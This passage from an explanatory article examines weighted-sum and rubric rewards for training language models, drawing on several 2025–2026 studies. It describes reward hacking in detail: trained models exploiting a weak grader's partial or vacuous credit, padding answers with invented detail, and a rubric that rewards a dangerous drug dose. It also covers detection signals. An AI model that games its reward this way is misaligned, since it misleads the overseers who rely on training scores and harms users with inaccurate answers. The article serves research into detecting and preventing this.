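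7. Use the simplest model that passes both the overall and the targeted tests. Repeat the targeted tests when the language model that writes the responses changes, because the new responses may combine good and bad qualities in ways that were rare in the original data.

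## Weighted sums as rewards in training

A weighted sum is fitted to the choices people made between existing responses. When a developer uses it as a reward, the language model learns to write responses that score higher, and these may combine good and bad qualities in ways that no judge has seen. The sum can therefore predict the recorded choices as well as any model could and still push training towards bad answers.

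### A perfect fit and a bad target

Suppose judges value a correct answer at 2 points, plus 0.4 for each mark of detail. A wrong answer starts at zero and loses 0.4 for each mark of detail. The recorded comparisons contain correct answers with up to four marks for detail, but the wrong answers in them are all brief and have none. If correctness is 1 or 0, the sum

S = 2 × correctness + 0.4 × detail

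equals the judges' own value for every response in the data. Given enough comparisons, logistic regression finds these weights, and no other model predicts the choices better.

A developer then uses S as the reward. On one hard question, the language model can write a correct answer with up to four marks of detail, but it can invent an unlimited amount of detail.

| Response | Correctness | Detail | S | Judges' own value |
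|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one sentence | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Correct, with everything the model knows | 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Wrong, one sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with invented detail | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

The invented answer earns the highest reward. According to S, 60% of judges would choose it over the full correct answer, but the judges' values imply that about 1 in 2,000 would.

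The developer could fix this by rejecting wrong answers, by giving no credit for detail beyond four marks, or by adding the product of correctness and detail. But nothing in the recorded comparisons shows that any of these changes is needed. The wrong answers in that data have no detail, so the product always equals the detail score and no fit can separate the two weights. Held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem either, so the developer would need targeted judgements of detailed wrong answers to find it.

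### Which scores rise first

Feature scores trade off at a constant rate in the weighted sum S, so training raises whichever score adds the most reward for a given change to the language model, until that score reaches its maximum.

The usual form of training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(S/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the feature scores of the starting model's responses are normally distributed, the average of feature k changes by

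(1/β) × Σⱼ wⱼ Cov(fₖ, fⱼ)

Here Cov is the covariance between two features across the starting model's responses, and a feature's covariance with itself is its variance.

For example, take the blue sky weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.2 for detail, and leave out readability. Suppose the model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 marks for correctness and 2.5 for detail, and that β is 1.

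| Correlation between correctness and detail | Change in correctness | Change in detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.125 | +1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.94 |
| −0.7 | −0.05 | +0.81 |

If detail and correctness are uncorrelated, detail rises ten times as much as correctness despite its smaller weight, because the answers vary far more in detail. If their correlation is −0.7, correctness falls even though its weight in the reward is positive. A negative correlation is plausible when a model has to invent facts to be detailed.

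Halving β doubles every change in the table, so optimising harder doesn't restore the balance between features. The proportions change only when detail approaches its maximum and can't vary much. An additive model whose curve for detail flattens would reduce the incentive earlier.

### An explicit sum against a holistic judge

Much of the recent evidence comes from rubrics, which list criteria with assigned weights instead of weights fitted to choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether a response met each criterion. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the response met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while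 avoiding a listed pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

They compared this explicit sum with a holistic reward, a single score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave each response based on the whole rubric. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely.

Training on either reward improved on the original model, and the holistic reward gave the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle". Their largest reported gain, 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, was for the holistic reward over a judge that had no rubric, so it doesn't measure the holistic reward's advantage over the explicit sum.

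One of their published rubrics shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric's seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3.

| Criterion | Weight | Bare correct answer: "about 150" | Worked answer that recommends all 780 |
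|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood result | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.19 | 0.38 |

These two answers are invented, but the criteria and weights come from the experiment. The answer with five times the recommended dose gets twice the reward of the other. A judge that reads the rubric as a whole can treat the wrong dose as decisive. This may be why the holistic reward did better, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

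Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list of generic criteria with equal weights, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. This list did worse than the rubrics written for each question, and they attribute the difference to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires. A compositional preference model also applies one generic list to every prompt, so it may have the same weakness when used as a reward.

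The exact weights seem to matter less than the criteria. The HealthBench score was 38.8% without importance labels in the rubrics and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. This resembles Dawes's finding that equal weights predict well once someone has chosen the right features.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes during training could have benefited from them again in the test. On a multiple-choice science test, which is less vulnerable to this problem, the holistic reward had a relative gain of up to 7% over the judge without a rubric.

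### Learning the grader's mistakes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper also from Scale AI, measured how far models exploit such mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, again with a normalised weighted sum as the reward and either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models from different companies graded the responses against the same rubrics.

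For each criterion that the training grader had newly marked as met, the researchers checked whether all three stronger models rejected it. They call the weighted share of such cases the exploitation rate.

| Training grader | Agreement with the stronger models | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
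| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training. The exploitation rate alone would be weak evidence of a decline, because it also rises when real improvements become rarer and the grader's errors stay equally common. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of exploitation with the weak grader.

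Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, "vacuous credit", in which a judge rewards empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

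These errors come from the extractor, so a better aggregator would not remove them. But even with the stronger grader, the rubric was not a safe training target. Strong judges preferred the trained model's responses when they used the rubric, but preferred the responses from before training when they compared the two without a rubric. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and worse overall.

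All the weights in those rubrics were positive, and much of the gain came from criteria that reward including certain content. With such a reward, adding a claim usually doesn't lower the score. Suppose each extra claim has a 20% chance of meeting a new criterion worth 0.05 and a 30% chance of being false in a way no criterion covers. Twenty extra claims then raise the expected reward by 0.2 and add six false statements on average. The evidence that this explains the decline is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also language models, which have their own biases.

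The researchers propose a warning signal that doesn't need an outside grader. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The signal tracked the stronger models' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. Because it relies on the rubric, it can't reveal qualities that are missing from the rubric.

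### Changing the weights or the rubric

Adding up points can give the same reward to responses that meet different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the verdicts as evidence about one hidden quality, as examiners do with answers to test questions. In the standard two-parameter form of item response theory, a response of quality θ meets criterion k with probability σ(aₖ(θ − bₖ)), where bₖ is the criterion's difficulty and aₖ is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones.

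If xₖ is 1 when the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is

Σ aₖ(xₖ − σ(aₖ(θ − bₖ)))

The verdicts enter this formula only through Σ aₖxₖ, which is another weighted sum, so the method gives better-justified weights but doesn't add interactions between criteria. It also assumes that every criterion indicates the same underlying quality, which fails if completeness improves while accuracy declines.

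*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimising one fixed list. If the criteria have equal weights and the number left out is fixed, the average reward over all subsets equals the reward from the full rubric. Any benefit must then come from how the randomness affects learning. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

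### Selecting by criteria that people can state

A rubric can also fail because judges value something that nobody has put into words. Spangher and colleagues claim that selecting for stated criteria loses this unstated part of people's preferences, while selecting for the whole preference keeps the stated part. They tested this by choosing among finished texts and left reinforcement learning to future work.

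In their first experiment, one language model wrote 16 candidates for each prompt at a fixed temperature (the setting that controls randomness). They found no detectable difference between selection by criteria and selection by a model trained on the full text, and they attribute this to the candidates being too similar. A third of the criteria gave every candidate the same score. The scores of two full-text models correlated at 0.89 across prompts but at only 0.21 among candidates for the same prompt, so the rankings from both methods were mostly noise.

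The researchers then built more varied sets, using three families of language models, several writing instructions, and human-written texts for the same prompt. They took each model's top-ranked text and recorded where it stood in the other model's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random pick would average 0.5. The table excludes one family because the full-text model favoured that family's answers on Math Stack Exchange.

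| Texts | Full-text model's pick, ranked by criteria | Criteria-based pick, ranked by the full-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, 402 prompts | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Jokes, 300 prompts | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Maths answers, 150 questions | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| All of these | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The overall difference is only 0.023, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.042, and it is reversed for maths. The paper's main text gives the two overall figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look much larger.

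The difference is also hard to interpret. If two scores are jointly normal, the text ranked highest on each should do equally well on the other, even if one score contains more information. Spangher and colleagues suggest that texts with the highest scores on the criteria may have less of the unstated qualities, or that scoring each criterion on four levels may be too coarse. They have not distinguished between these explanations.

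The criteria-based model also did not consistently choose worse-looking texts. People had written a quarter of the stories in the larger fiction test. The criteria-based model picked a human-written story for 74% of the prompts, and the full-text model did so for 55%. If human stories were generally better, this counts against the claim. The criteria-based model appears to have used decision trees, so the experiment tests stated criteria in general more than weighted sums.

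### Training overall and attribute scores together

Attribute ratings can also help a standard preference model without making up its final score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, built a system called SMORM in which one language model feeds two sets of output weights. One produces an overall score and learns from pairwise judgements. The other produces scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity and learns from numerical ratings. If h(y) is the network's representation of response y, the loss is the sum of two averages:

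average of −log σ(u·(h(A) − h(B))) + average of ‖Vh(y) − r‖²

A is the preferred response in a pair, r is the list of attribute ratings for a response, and u and V are the output weights. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

The researchers used several preference models for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405, and for reinforcement learning, then scored the results with a larger preference model. When they trained with an ordinary preference model built from the small Gemma 2B as the reward, the scores from the larger model rose and then fell, but with SMORM they kept rising. With the stronger Mistral 7B and prompts from a new source, the ordinary model showed no clear overoptimisation, though SMORM still did better than the leading alternative.

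SMORM's overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so the attribute ratings seem to help by improving the shared representation. Training the two parts separately and averaging their scores was less reliable. In one best-of-n test, this did worse than the ordinary model because the attribute scores were poor.

One of the paper's theorems concerns the average attribute score, r_m, and the overall score, r_s. If the representations are bounded, their covariances are positive definite and the two kinds of data broadly agree, then

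r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

for some constants c and ε. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a high overall score ensures reasonable quality on the attributes. The guarantee is weak, because any two bounded scores satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough. It also limits only the average, so correctness could fall while the other attributes rise.

According to another theorem, training the two outputs jointly gives each a lower error in large samples than training it alone. This is plausible when one representation suits both tasks, since each dataset then helps to estimate it. The theorem assumes that the two tasks share a set of true parameters, so it doesn't cover errors from a misspecified model.

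Joint training improved the attribute scores. For a Mistral 7B model, their plain average rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on the original RewardBench. An overseer can read that average, which is an equally weighted sum. But the optimisation results concern only the overall score and its combination with the attributes, so they don't show that the average would be safe to optimise alone.

### What named criteria limit and reveal

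Named criteria limit what training can exploit. A criterion with a tenth of the total weight can add at most a tenth of the maximum reward, whereas a standard preference model usually has no such limit on any one quality. This may help explain why Go and colleagues' compositional models held up better than a standard model under best-of-n sampling. The protection is incomplete, because irrelevant features of the text may still raise the scores from an extractor that reads the whole response.

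Optimising a rubric doesn't always produce padding. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the average response became a third shorter. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the same prompts were used to choose which version of the model to keep. The criteria also came from an instruction-following test, where extra text may be less useful than in a medical explanation.

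Developers can also correct a named criterion during training. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reviews training progress and revises the rubric. Its instructions include an example in which a criterion for wit led to sarcasm, so the reviewer tightened the criterion. With a standard preference model, a developer would first have to work out that wit was the problem.

A rising score doesn't by itself show that the responses have improved. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, anyone watching only the training reward would have seen steady progress. *Rubric Dropout* therefore uses a stronger judge from another model family to measure the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. A developer could track these disagreements for each criterion to see which ones to rewrite, and compare responses without the rubric to help find qualities it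 leaves out.
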